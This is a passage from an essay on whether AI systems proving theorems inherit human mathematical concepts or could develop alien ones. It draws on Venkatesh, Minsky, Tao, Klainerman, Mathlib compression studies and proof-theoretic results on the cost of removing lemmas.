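However, equivalent definitions can differ enormously in length and in the computation needed to use them. *Matroid complexity and non-succinct descriptions* (Mayhew, 2013) shows this for ten ways of describing a matroid. Suppose we have 40 objects in 20 pairs, and a set is independent if it contains at most one object from each pair. This matroid has 20 circuits and 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, bases. Now suppose we have three matroids on the same objects and want to know whether some set of a given size is independent in all three. If we have the lists of bases, we can compare every combination of three, and the work grows only moderately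 with the length of the lists. If we have the lists of circuits, the problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have none known. The question is easier with bases partly because those lists are already so long. A solver with a huge memory could therefore have good reason to store bases where a person would store circuits.

Venkatesh gives an example of a definition that suits only machines. William McCune used a theorem-proving program called OTTER to show that a single equation defines a group:

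x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

The proof takes about thirty lines, and even the individual steps are hard to follow. Venkatesh says he could never use this definition in a course. Yet it describes exactly the groups that students learn about.

### How mathematicians have rewritten their own language

Venkatesh also uses "cryptomorphism" more loosely, for translations between two ways of thinking about the same mathematics, even when the translation has gaps. He expects machines to bring about a change of this kind, because they can save us mental effort that we now use concepts to save. An appendix to one of his own papers develops an elaborate conceptual apparatus to decide whether a single sign is positive or negative. If a machine could have found the sign, he and his co-author would not have built the apparatus. After enough changes like this, he thinks, a mathematician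 of today and one of the near future might need great effort to understand each other.

Mathematicians went through several such rewritings of algebra and algebraic geometry in the twentieth century. David Mumford, who lived through one of them, recalled that Oscar Zariski and Jean-Pierre Serre were doing the same thing in totally different languages.

Another of Venkatesh's cases shows what mathematicians can lose by rewriting older work. Heinrich Weber, who did long calculations by hand, used three related functions where modern textbooks prefer a single one, called j. j is more elegant, but Weber's functions often have much simpler values. At √−11, one of them is a solution of x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0, while the matching equation for j contains the number 653,249,011,576,832. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher, used the relations between Weber's functions to settle Gauss's question about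 which number systems built from square roots of negative numbers keep unique factorisation. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death, partly because he was an outsider and Weber's work contained imprecisions. Venkatesh suspects that the unfashionable style also contributed.

The way a result is stated can also make a discovery harder to see. Numerical analysts write a matrix (a square table of numbers) as a product QR of two simpler matrices, multiply these in the opposite order to get RQ, and repeat the steps on RQ. Under mild conditions, the numbers on the diagonal approach the eigenvalues of the original matrix, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. Pure mathematicians know the factorisation as a theorem about replacing a set of directions with perpendicular ones, and in that form it hardly makes sense to reverse the order. They did not discover the method,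 and few of those Venkatesh asked had heard of it.

The hypergeometric function, an infinite sum studied by Euler and Gauss, comes closest to a real failure to translate older mathematics into modern theories. Venkatesh took a list of standard facts about it and looked for a natural derivation of each in two modern theories. Each theory explained some of the facts but not others, and he found no natural place in either for the function's continued fraction.

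In all of these cases, people rewrote the work of other people, and Venkatesh says he does not intend them to show anything directly about machines. They do show that two languages for the same mathematics can lead to different discoveries. But people eventually translated between the languages, and Venkatesh also gives examples of separate languages leading to the same discovery. Mathematicians and physicists, for instance, independently found that an important family of continuous groups comes in pairs.

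Venkatesh's one recent example from a machine is milder than his historical ones. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, had to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large enough. Venkatesh's training led him to consider remainders on division by a prime, because there he can divide as in ordinary algebra. After some work this took him to the primes that divide ab + 1. AlphaProof went straight to remainders on division by ab + 1 itself, which is often not prime.

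For a = 2 and b = 4, ab + 1 is 9. Nine divides both 2⁵ + 4 = 36 and 4⁵ + 2 = 1,026, but it divides neither 2⁶ + 4 = 68 nor 4⁶ + 2 = 4,098. The remainders repeat every six steps, so the greatest common divisor never settles. A similar argument rules out every pair except a = b = 1. Venkatesh infers that arithmetic with a prime stands out to us partly because it suits our habits. However, the machine's different route did not need a new concept, and he says a number theorist can easily go between the two approaches.

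### Limits that machines share

The best reply to all of these arguments is that machines have limits too. Minsky argues that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and so must be able to reuse a finished piece of thinking as a single unit. He points out that a scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion combinations of features. A learner that did not group them would never see the same thing twice, and so could not learn from experience.

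Searching for proofs is no easier. In an example from Asvin G., a proof has ten steps with a hundred choices at each, which makes 100¹⁰ possible paths. A machine that searches a million times faster than a person can look only three steps further, because 100³ is a million. Speed alone will not get a machine through a long proof, so it will also need to store and reuse results, and it will need general objects.

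The reply refutes the idea that a powerful machine could do without general objects, but it doesn't settle which ones the machine would have. Weber's three functions and the modern j are both reusable, and each takes less work than the other for some purposes.

A person has to grasp a definition in a few lines, but a machine might easily reuse one with several hundred conditions, so the need to reuse results does not keep definitions small enough for people. The machine would gain from such a definition only if mathematics contains useful concepts of that size that do not break down into smaller ones. Minsky's argument that simple ideas have no near rivals does not settle this, because he accepts that it fails for complicated ones. The most plausible version of the alien position is therefore that machines would share our small concepts and add larger ones that we cannot take in.

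### Whether a model means what we mean

We might not notice if a machine used different concepts. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models*, adapt a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. A hypothetical operation called "quus" gives the same answers as addition until the total passes some number larger than any people have used, and different answers after that. Every sum anyone has done fits quus as well as it fits addition. A language model learns from a finite number of examples, so we cannot tell from its past answers which of the two it has learned. The same goes for any other concept or rule of inference. Even if the model gets 2 + 2 = 4 once, it might treat the sum differently on line 1,389 of some later proof.

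People also learn from a finite number of examples, so the puzzle about quus raises the same doubt about them. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such differences between people to be rare and easy to correct, whereas language models already respond in strange and unpredictable ways. But then the case for treating models differently rests entirely on that observation, since the puzzle applies equally to everyone. The observation is also out of date. Tanswell and Berg mention early models that could prove √2 irrational but often failed with √3. They add that newer models do much better, and Alpöge has since used one to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passes every check in Lean.

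Minsky's sparseness principle is a reason to trust both people and machines, because a learner that tries simple ideas first will almost surely settle on the simpler of two meanings that fit everything it has seen. Addition is simpler than quus, which is addition with an extra condition. Simplicity depends on the notation, but a learner would need a peculiar notation to find quus simpler.

People can also do mathematics together without thinking about it in the same way. Venkatesh admits that he does not really know the axioms for a group, and that he thinks with a muddle of examples, properties and pictures. Another mathematician's muddle is presumably different, but the written axioms let them work together. A model can use the same axioms. In a Lean proof, Mathlib's definition determines what "+" means, whatever the model has learned, and the kernel rejects any step that would be valid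 only for quus.

Tanswell and Berg do not think that computer checking removes the problem, because a language model that translates an ordinary proof into a formal language may mistranslate it. This is a fair worry about translated proofs, but it doesn't apply when people have fixed the formal statement and the model writes its proof directly in Lean. The check still doesn't show which concepts guided the model's search. But quus would be a poor example of an alien framework even if a model did use it, since one sentence is enough to explain it.

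### Agreement among machines

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which is related to Wentworth's hypothesis, holds that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical picture of reality even when they learn from different kinds of data. If so, their concepts might be easier for us to recognise. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later analysis, correcting for model size, found much weaker evidence of overall agreement, though the models still tended to agree about which things are close neighbours.

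Other objections are philosophical. To get the laws of heat from the motion of particles, a physicist has to decide which details to lump together, and the motion itself does not determine that choice. Physics also uses different theories at different scales, and their concepts do not merge smoothly into one another. A learner working at another scale might therefore need other concepts. Besides, today's models all learn from what people chose to record.

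The point about scale does not apply well to pure mathematics, which has no instruments or physical sizes. Still, the hypergeometric function shows that a single modern theory may not explain everything about an object. The point about data applies directly, because models learn mathematics from human papers and textbooks.

Even if machines all used the same concepts, we might not understand them. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model uses and for which people have no adequate concept, and they point out that two independent models could arrive at the same one. They use a counting argument to show that such distinctions are possible. We could put all finite descriptions into one endless list, but no list could include every property of an idealised, infinite space of internal states, so most of these properties have no description. This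 argument has little bearing on real models, because they run on finite machines, and every property of a finite set of states has some description, although it may be far too long to be useful. Pierucci and colleagues leave open whether trained models contain xeno-representations, and propose looking for them by locating a distinction inside a model, altering it and measuring the effects before anyone can say what it means.

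So a concept could be both forced and alien. A hard problem might be impossible to solve without a particular concept, and that concept might be too large for a person to grasp. Ruelle imagined a theorem with an impenetrable statement, which could be an example. Experiments with artificial communities of solvers might one day show independent AI systems repeatedly arriving at the same unreadable definition. That would be evidence that the problem requires the concept, even though no human mathematician had thought of it.

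## The case that AI inherits human concepts and explains them badly

Today's models are far from independent, because they were all trained on the same papers and textbooks. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, points out that this material is the product of centuries of people building and rebuilding theories. A model that uses ideals to factorise numbers was trained on texts about ideals, so it is no coincidence that it uses the same concept as human mathematicians.

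If AI models inherit their concepts from human mathematics, their use of those concepts is weaker evidence that mathematics requires them, though it isn't evidence against that view. When an AI proof uses groups, the problem may have required groups, or the model may have used them because it had already learned them. The proof looks the same either way. Models are also trained with rewards for correct answers, which may lead them to drop concepts that don't help, so the ones they keep are presumably useful. But this training does little to push a model to replace a concept that already works.

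An AI that borrows human concepts could still solve problems that defeated mathematicians. Bessis attributes this to the Overhang, his name for results that are within easy reach of published work but that nobody has noticed because the pieces lie in different fields. A professional mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers out of millions, while a model can train on all of them. Bessis once invented what he took to be an entirely new concept and used it to prove a well-known conjecture, then found that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a different branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance before he knew where his work was going.

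### Whether a machine has invented a concept

Sergiu Klainerman (2026), who studies the mathematics of black holes, argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the results so far do not show that AI can invent concepts and theories. He wrote the essay in October, after OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts. He was answering Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields Medallist, who had predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct. But he argues that a proof can settle a conjecture through a new idea, an extension of known methods or sheer calculation, and that these give different evidence about what AI will do next. He adds that famous open problems favour AI because people have already posed the question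 and developed the relevant concepts.

One of Klainerman's examples is the equation of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every such equation. Évariste Galois then attached a group to each equation, made up of the rearrangements of its solutions that preserve every algebraic relation between them. The structure of this group determines whether such a formula can solve the equation. For x⁵ − 2 = 0, the group has 20 elements, and we can break it down in steps that correspond to extracting roots. For x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0, the group contains all 120 rearrangements of the five solutions, and no such breakdown exists. Klainerman says that Galois's framework transformed algebra, while Abel's original proof is essentially forgotten. Nothing AI had produced by October persuaded him that it could do what Galois did.

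He traces the difference partly to training data. Papers record ideas after someone has put them into words, and leave out the thinking that produced them. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives the example of Turing, whose 1936 paper depended on noticing that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. Textbooks on computation define the Turing machine but can't teach a reader to notice such things.

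Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto saw a similar gap in the AI solutions to First Proof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians released in February 2026 as a test. In a passage that Bessis quotes, Litt observed that human authors often developed useful new objects and terms as they wrote, while the models "usually just plow ahead".

Klainerman's argument has weakened since October, mainly because of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Tao had expected to need new mathematics or a new connection. In a letter quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that the proof grew out of two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, one of them "new and shocking". Alpöge guided Claude to the right general setting, where they looked at chains of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly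 symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Theta lifts are a human concept, but the chain Claude suggested seems to be new. It is too early to say whether the proof contains a general object, because that depends on what else people can do with it.

Klainerman's standard is also very high. Galois built on Joseph-Louis Lagrange's earlier study of rearranged solutions, and mathematicians took decades to see how widely his groups applied, so nobody could have recognised their importance within a few weeks.

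Klainerman also asks what quantity a machine could optimise that would lead it to discover algebra or quantum mechanics, and suggests that optimisation cannot produce new frameworks. We could ask the same about brains, since natural selection never rewarded anyone for inventing calculus. Rating a concept by how much it shortens other proofs would also give a machine a rough target. His suggestion is therefore much less secure than his description of the record, which still more or less holds because no definition introduced by an AI has yet been nearly as successful as the definition of a group.

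### What a finished proof leaves out

The claim that AI proofs are mainly badly explained could be true even if machines do invent concepts. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe a proof as a core of deduction surrounded by a "penumbra" of other reasoning about why the argument works, where else it might apply and how someone could reconstruct it.

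Someone who understands the proof that no fraction equals √2 also knows things that aren't part of the proof. They know that the same argument works for √3, with multiples of 3 in place of even numbers. They also know that it has to fail for √4, which is just 2, and they can identify the step that fails. That step assumes that a number is a multiple of 4 whenever its square is, and 2 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the √2 proof without any of this knowledge.

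People tend to supply the penumbra as they write. Klowden and Tao warn that a model trained only to produce formally correct proofs could produce "odorless" ones, which pass every test but give much less insight than expected. Smooth prose can make this worse. Human authors often leave an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma where they struggled, and readers can take it as a sign to slow down. Tao worries that AI polish removes these signs, and adds that AI writing often spends too long on trivial steps and rushes through the new ones.

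Tao divides solving a problem into five stages, starting with generating a proof and adding each later stage because the earlier ones aren't enough. If mathematicians only tried to generate proofs, most proofs of famous conjectures would be wrong, so they also have to verify them. A verified proof may still mean nothing to anyone, so somebody has to explain it. A clear explanation achieves little until other mathematicians digest the result, by which Tao means accepting it and using it in their own work. Finally, they incorporate it into the theory of the field by stating it in its natural generality, replacing the first proof with the right one, and teaching it to students. AI and proof checkers have greatly sped up generation and verification. Tao considers incorporation the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one where AI can help least.

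The Riemann code has been through two of the five stages that a textbook account of ideals has completed, so it would be fairer to compare the code with people's first proofs, which can also be very hard to read. The proof that certain black holes are stable, to which Klainerman contributed, fills well over two thousand pages of highly technical papers. Klainerman says he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter and more conceptual proof.

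### Badly explained or too complex

HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports interviews, recorded before the Riemann announcement, in which mathematicians imagined a machine-checked proof that no one understood. Litt said people might fail to understand a proof because the explanation was inadequate or because the proof was so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. He thought a proof that complex would make people more confident of a conjecture they already believed, but would hardly change their working lives. If a proof seemed at all understandable, many mathematicians would try to work it out, and AI could help them.

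The Riemann proof could still turn out to use either human concepts or alien ones. When Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. But the length of the shortest version a person could follow matters more, and that may be far smaller. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University condensed OpenAI's 49-page proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis into half a page within weeks.

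A short version of an AI proof shows that the original was badly explained. But failing to find one doesn't show that the proof is too complex, because nobody can search through every shorter text. The claim that an AI proof is merely badly explained is therefore hard to refute.

### Viazovska's proof in Lean

Human ideas about sphere packing have ended up as unreadable code, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies worked out what properties a function would need to prove that an arrangement of equal balls is the densest possible. Maryna Viazovska constructed such a function for eight dimensions in 2016, and later solved the problem in 24 dimensions with collaborators. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to put the eight-dimensional proof into Lean. The project began in March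 2024, and Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., did the final stages in February 2026. The company also announced a formalization of the 24-dimensional proof in *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026).

The human team had mixed feelings. Its account on a Lean community page says that Gauss first filled 30 gaps, including a calculation that had held the team up for months. The company then stopped writing to the team, which did not learn why for more than two months. When the code arrived, one mathematician asked in *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread opened by Hariharan (2026), what had happened to that calculation. Whole folders had apparently replaced the files that used to contain it.

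Bessis objects that the resulting 200,000 lines have no intelligible interface. In programming, an interface is the part of a program that others can use without reading the rest. Mathlib's definitions and general theorems serve this purpose. Ordinary software is useful if it runs well and does what its users want, but a Lean proof never runs in that sense. Once checked, it is useful only in other proofs. Bessis therefore argues that a correct but unintelligible proof adds nothing to mathematics. He expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, like Mathlib, and a layer he calls "Mathslop", made up of results whose proofs no one has understood.

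Here too, the state of the code isn't evidence of alien concepts, because people had understood Viazovska's proof for years before the code was written. But they can always go back to her papers, whereas the Riemann proof has no original papers to consult.

Participants in the forum thread started by Poiroux (2025), *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, described further gaps in an earlier Gauss project, on a precise estimate of the number of primes up to a given size. Filippo Nuccio reported searching the code for "structure" and "class", the words Lean users write to define new kinds of object. He found neither, and said that a human team would have invented some. Jason Rute counted about 30 definitions, all of them very basic. Another participant replied that AI builds abstractions when its instructions tell it to, and otherwise writes flat code. If so, the missing abstractions reflect the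 task Gauss was given more than its abilities.

An AI system may explain a proof badly because it has not found the concept that would make the explanation short, so the problem may not be only one of writing. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, whom Bessis quotes, says that turning a single formal proof into library mathematics often changes the definitions and sometimes the statement. Good explanation can therefore require new concepts. In AI Fails' *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem an AI had solved complains that the AI's proof went through complications where a person would have stopped to look for something simpler.

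### Translating Lean back into mathematics

François Charton, an engineer at the company AxiomMath, is more optimistic. He told Physics World (*AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026) that software can turn a Lean proof back into a sketch, a list of lemmas or ordinary language. This is surely right in a narrow sense, since every line of Lean has a definite meaning that a model can put into words. But a translation may help little, as Alpöge's 250,000 pages show. The translator also has to decide what to leave out and work out the surrounding context, which the code does not contain.

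Models may be able to do that too. According to Superinteressante, Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales reads AI-written papers by asking a model for the new ideas and the general picture, then trying to fill in the details himself. *Math after AI*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that abstraction has already compressed thousands of years of science into an undergraduate degree, and will let AI compress its own findings for us. In April, Bessis thought that current models had almost no ability to reorganise a proof in this way, though he expected machines to acquire it eventually. He considers this ability necessary for any mathematics, including the superhuman kind.

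### When models learn from other models

Whether AI inherits human concepts depends on where its training data comes from, and that may change. Tao expects AI-generated proofs to accumulate faster than people can check, explain or absorb them. A future model might therefore learn most of its mathematics from texts that earlier models wrote.

At first this would probably change little, because those texts would use human vocabulary, but it could make existing habits harder to change. Klowden and Tao give a small example from a website of open problems, where Tao helped start an effort to post what AI search tools had found in the literature about each problem. The tools then began to treat these reports as authoritative, which interfered with later searches for papers the first ones had missed. A definition could become entrenched in the same way, just because earlier models had used it. Agreement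 between models would then be even weaker evidence that a problem forces a concept.

AI explanations could improve or worsen. Code like Gauss's contains many correct proofs but few useful abstractions, so a model trained on it might learn to do without abstractions. But models can also record their failed attempts, which human papers mostly omit, and training on those records might supply some of what Klainerman says is missing from finished texts.

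Over a longer period, rewards could matter more than the original texts. If developers reward models for correct proofs, a definition that helps later models prove things will tend to survive whether or not people can read it. Mathlib's human maintainers would slow this as long as models had to build on its definitions. Without that restriction, inheritance would explain less about each new generation of models. If models still used groups and ideals after many generations, that would be some evidence that the problems require them, though the models might never have had a reason to give up the concepts they began with.

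## Whether more computing power removes the need for concepts

If later models stop inheriting human concepts, they may not need others in their place. Asvin G. argues that people rely on concepts because their ability to calculate is so limited, which suggests that a machine with enough computing power could manage with very few. We can partly calculate how much computing a concept saves.

### What a sub-goal saves

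Suppose a proof has d steps and a solver has b choices at each one. There are b^d possible paths, and a blind search may have to try about that many. Now suppose the solver already has k − 1 intermediate statements that divide the proof into k equal parts. It can search for each part separately, which takes about b^(d/k) attempts per part and k·b^(d/k) in total. With 10 choices per step and 12 steps, blind search takes about 10¹², or a trillion, attempts. Three intermediate statements divide the proof into four parts of three steps each, which reduces the total to about 4 × 10³, or 4,000.

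The solver first has to find the sub-goals. As many as 1,000 statements lie three steps from the start, a million lie six steps away and a billion lie nine steps away. If the solver treats every one of them as a possible sub-goal, it is back to a trillion attempts. But its guesses don't have to be very good. Suppose it can list 20 candidates for each of the three sub-goals, with the right one among them. It then searches three steps ahead from the start and from every candidate. That makes 61 searches of 1,000 paths, or 61,000 attempts. A blind search takes about 16 million times as many.

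Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) make similar estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. A solver that works forwards from the axioms and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet needs about 2·b^(d/2) attempts, or two million in our example. If it first finds every tenth step and then fills in the gaps, it needs about C·b^(d/10) attempts, where C is a constant. The second estimate assumes that the solver tries only about b candidates for each milestone, although up to b¹⁰ statements may lie ten steps away. Most of the reduction therefore comes from judging well which statements to try as milestones.

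In their simplified picture, the time needed to find a proof grows exponentially with its length, at a rate that depends on how many choices the solver considers at each step. With ten choices per step, a thousand times more computing power allows proofs to be three steps longer. If training has cut the average to 1.1, it allows about 72 more steps. So extra computing power helps much more when training has narrowed the choices, and a machine trained this way may not need to name anything. But even at 1.1 choices per step, a proof of 10,000 steps would take about 10⁴¹⁴ attempts. To prove such a result, the machine has to shorten the proof with results it can reuse, because a sub-goal used only once doesn't make the proof shorter.

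### What definitions save

Suppose we have thirty definitions. The first uses some basic expression twice, and each of the others uses the one before it twice. All thirty fit on a page. But if we keep replacing the defined terms in the last one with their meanings until none are left, we get 2³⁰, or about a billion, copies of the basic expression.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, found much the same pattern in Mathlib. They traced about 460,000 items from the library down through the definitions and theorems each one uses to Lean's basic terms. Some items have about 300 layers beneath them. The typical written length stays between roughly 50 and 120 words and symbols however many layers there are, but the length when unfolded into basic terms about doubles with each layer. The longest item when unfolded, a result in algebraic geometry, has about 10¹⁰⁴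 terms. Barkeshli and colleagues report that it takes about 600 lines as written.

Barkeshli and colleagues expect that even machines a billion times faster than people will have to keep to mathematics that can be compressed in this way. The Mathlib figures suggest why, since a billion is about 2³⁰ and a billionfold increase in speed would therefore make up for losing only about 30 layers out of 300.

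However, a computer doesn't have to write out an unfolded proof in full. It can store each distinct passage once and point to it wherever it recurs. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, used this method on a personal laptop to measure Mathlib proofs that would become at least 2³⁰⁰ times longer if written out without their intermediate claims. So machines can do some of this reuse without choosing any concepts. But the method finds only exact repetitions. It would not replace separate proofs about particular groups with one theorem about groups in general, because those proofs contain different text.

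Theorems may also compress mathematics more than definitions do. When Aksenov and colleagues kept only the definitions as shorthand, they found little compression. Most of the saving comes from proved results that people can cite, although many of these would be hard to state without the definitions. Because people wrote Mathlib for other people, its short entries may also partly reflect human habits.

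Aksenov and colleagues compare two toy languages to explain why human mathematics compresses so well. In one, only the number of times each symbol occurs matters, so a few new words, like "ten", "hundred" and "thousand", greatly shorten every long expression. In the other, order matters and every string is allowed, so there are too many strings for a moderate-sized vocabulary to shorten most of them by more than a constant factor. Mathlib behaves like the first language, so the researchers conclude that human mathematics is a thin, compressible part of everything provable.

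For other problems, better concepts may not help anyone, and more computing power helps only a little. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". The known general methods for proving that a typical large formula can never be true are not much better than checking exponentially many cases. Carbone and Semmes, in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, explain that if every such fact had a reasonably short proof, two classes of problems called NP and co-NP would be the same, which few experts believe. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, describe a related result by Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin that needs no unproved assumption. It shows that some true statements about adding whole numbers, without multiplication, have no proof of practical length, whichever reasonable axioms we choose.

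### What it costs to remove lemmas

Logicians can say more exactly how much lemmas help. The proof that no fraction equals √2 uses the lemma about odd squares twice, once for p and once for q. We could remove the lemma by writing out its proof in both places. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas can always be removed in a similar way in pure logic. Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut, so his result is called cut elimination. Every formula left in the proof is then part of the final statement, apart from substitutions for variables.

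Lemmas are never strictly necessary in pure logic, but removing them can make proofs much longer. Carbone and Semmes give the example of the pigeonhole principle: if we put n + 1 balls into n boxes, some box must contain at least two. We can write this for a particular n using only true-or-false variables, such as "ball 3 is in box 2". The length of the shortest proof then grows exponentially with n without lemmas, but no faster than some power of n with them.

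Lemmas about methods can save far more. Take a rule that turns any step into the same step done twice, so "add 1" becomes "add 2". Applying the rule twice gives four repetitions of the original step, applying it four times gives 16, and applying it 16 times gives 65,536. If one more line applies it 65,536 times, the number of repetitions has nearly 20,000 digits. Each line takes only a few words, but without such lemmas we would have to write out every repetition.

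Around 1980 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov proved that some logical statements have short proofs with lemmas, while their shortest proofs without lemmas grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) states formally that no "elementary" function limits the size of the proofs without lemmas. George Boolos later found an inference that takes a few pages to prove with lemmas, but Aryal recounts that a proof without them would not fit in the physical universe.

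No realistic increase in computing power could make up for a difference like that. But the theorem concerns the worst cases, and ordinary mathematics is far from them. Aryal found that 74% of the intermediate claims inside Mathlib proofs are used exactly once, so they organise the argument without shortening it. Even perfect sharing of repeated passages would halve the length of only about 2% of the proofs. Removing all of a typical Mathlib project's own lemmas roughly doubles its length. The savings become enormous only when we follow the layers down through the whole library.

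Aryal made the same measurements on 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. These proofs contain more than three times as many intermediate claims per hundred steps as Mathlib's, yet 40% of them are longer with their claims than without, against 13% in Mathlib. They also achieve only 31% of the shortening available from naming repeated passages, against 73% in Mathlib. Part of that gap comes from automatic tools that write repetitive code. In proofs that don't call such tools, the figures are 55% and 86%. So the AI states plenty of sub-goals but doesn't reuse results as much as it could. This makes sense for a system under pressure to find proofs, because a sub-goal can greatly reduce the computation a search needs even if the solver never uses it again. We can learn little about general objects from this measure, since it also counts only exact repetitions.

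The theorem about lemmas shows that a solver needs some lemmas, but not that it needs the human ones. Different collections might shorten the same proofs equally well, and in principle they might not even translate into each other. Barkeshli and colleagues mention pairs of formal systems that prove the same statements, although no computable function bounds how much longer a proof can become when we translate it. Mathematics in one such system could be alien to someone who knew only the other. But the examples come from strong systems of arithmetic that logicians study, and nobody has shown a similar gap between two useful ways of doing number theory.

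### Which concepts are worth their cost

Barkeshli and colleagues picture mathematics as a hypergraph in order to compare possible collections of concepts. An ordinary graph links points in pairs, while a hypergraph can link several points at once, which suits deduction because one step often combines several facts. In their universal proof hypergraph, the points are all the provable statements in some formal system and the links are single deductions. Human mathematics is a tiny region of this hypergraph. The number of statements grows very quickly. If we start with ten and keep joining every pair from the latest batch with "and", we have about 10³² after five rounds, hardly any of them worth knowing.

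A larger structural hypergraph contains everything we can write in the system, including functions, definitions and false statements, and its links show how each expression is built. An abstraction replaces a region of either hypergraph with one new point. A theorem replaces a long argument this way, and a definition replaces a long expression. Later proofs become shorter, but each new point also gives the solver another option at every later step. This makes searching harder, so the solver has to be selective about what it names.

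From research on programs that write programs, Barkeshli and colleagues take a formula for the value of an abstraction A:

value of A = cost of the existing proofs − cost of A − cost of the proofs rewritten with A

Suppose fifty proofs contain the same 20-line passage, which takes up 1,000 lines in total. Writing it out once and citing it in one line of each proof saves 1,000 − 20 − 50 = 930 lines. If only one proof contains the passage, doing this adds a line. An abstraction may also be good because it simplifies many statements that already matter, works in several formal systems, or helps people make sense of the physical world. Different reasoners will probably find different abstractions useful, but whether there are alien forms of mathematics remains an open question.

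Counting how often people use something is not enough to identify important mathematics. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, mapped 8.4 million links between 308,129 items and found that the most central items tend to be part of Lean's machinery, not important mathematics. About half of the links connect items that people file under different headings. A machine that learned only from these links might organise the library quite differently.

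Abstractions also take a long time to find. Barkeshli and colleagues guess that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the abstraction, because a solver has to build it piece by piece. This casts doubt on the idea that machines will use definitions with several hundred conditions, because a large increase in computing power would let a machine find only slightly larger abstractions, unless training had already greatly narrowed its choices. Building definitions in layers avoids this problem, since each layer can be small. An alien framework is therefore more likely to have many layers of small, unfamiliar definitions than a few gigantic ones, and people could at least read it one layer at a time.

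### Proofs that managed with few concepts

A problem from a 1990 American school competition shows on a small scale how calculation can replace an idea. The task is to find the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0

A good student notices the repeated expression and writes a for x² − 10x − 29. The equation becomes 1/a + 1/(a − 16) − 2/(a − 40) = 0, which simplifies to a = 10 and leads to x = 13. Macbeth proves the same answer in Lean without this substitution, by clearing the fractions and using a standard algorithm to show that (x − 13)(x + 3) = 0. The algorithm works by finding a Gröbner basis, a convenient set of generators for an ideal, so the calculation that replaces the student's substitution depends on one of the general objects that this discussion began with.

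Some much harder problems have also given way to calculation. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins proposed three equations as axioms for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference to "or", and the third is

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x

Every Boolean algebra obeys these equations, but Robbins couldn't prove that only Boolean algebras do. Dean and Naibo describe how Steve Winker, working without a computer, reduced the problem to showing that some x and y satisfy (x or y) = x. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP derived equations for about eight days until it proved that such x and y exist. The resulting proof fits on a page. Mathematicians have since rewritten it to be easier to follow, but the new versions are still mostly symbol manipulation.

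In 2000 Stephen Wolfram found a single equation that is enough for all of Boolean algebra:

((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r

Here p·q means "not both p and q". Wolfram searched systematically through small equations, ruled out those that also hold in other systems, and used a theorem-proving program to derive the usual laws from this equation. One version of the proof has about a hundred steps, most of them long and apparently meaningless equations. Twenty-five years later, an essay by Wolfram was still asking whether anyone could understand it.

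Dean and Naibo argue that successes like McCune's are refined brute force, applied to statements that a finite search can confirm if they are true. In 2024 they knew of no famous open problem whose solution could fairly be credited to a computer, and they expected such problems to stay hard for machines. AI progress in 2026 has made that expectation out of date. Their description of the older proofs is more accurate, although even EQP did not succeed by brute force alone, since it needed Winker's sub-goal.

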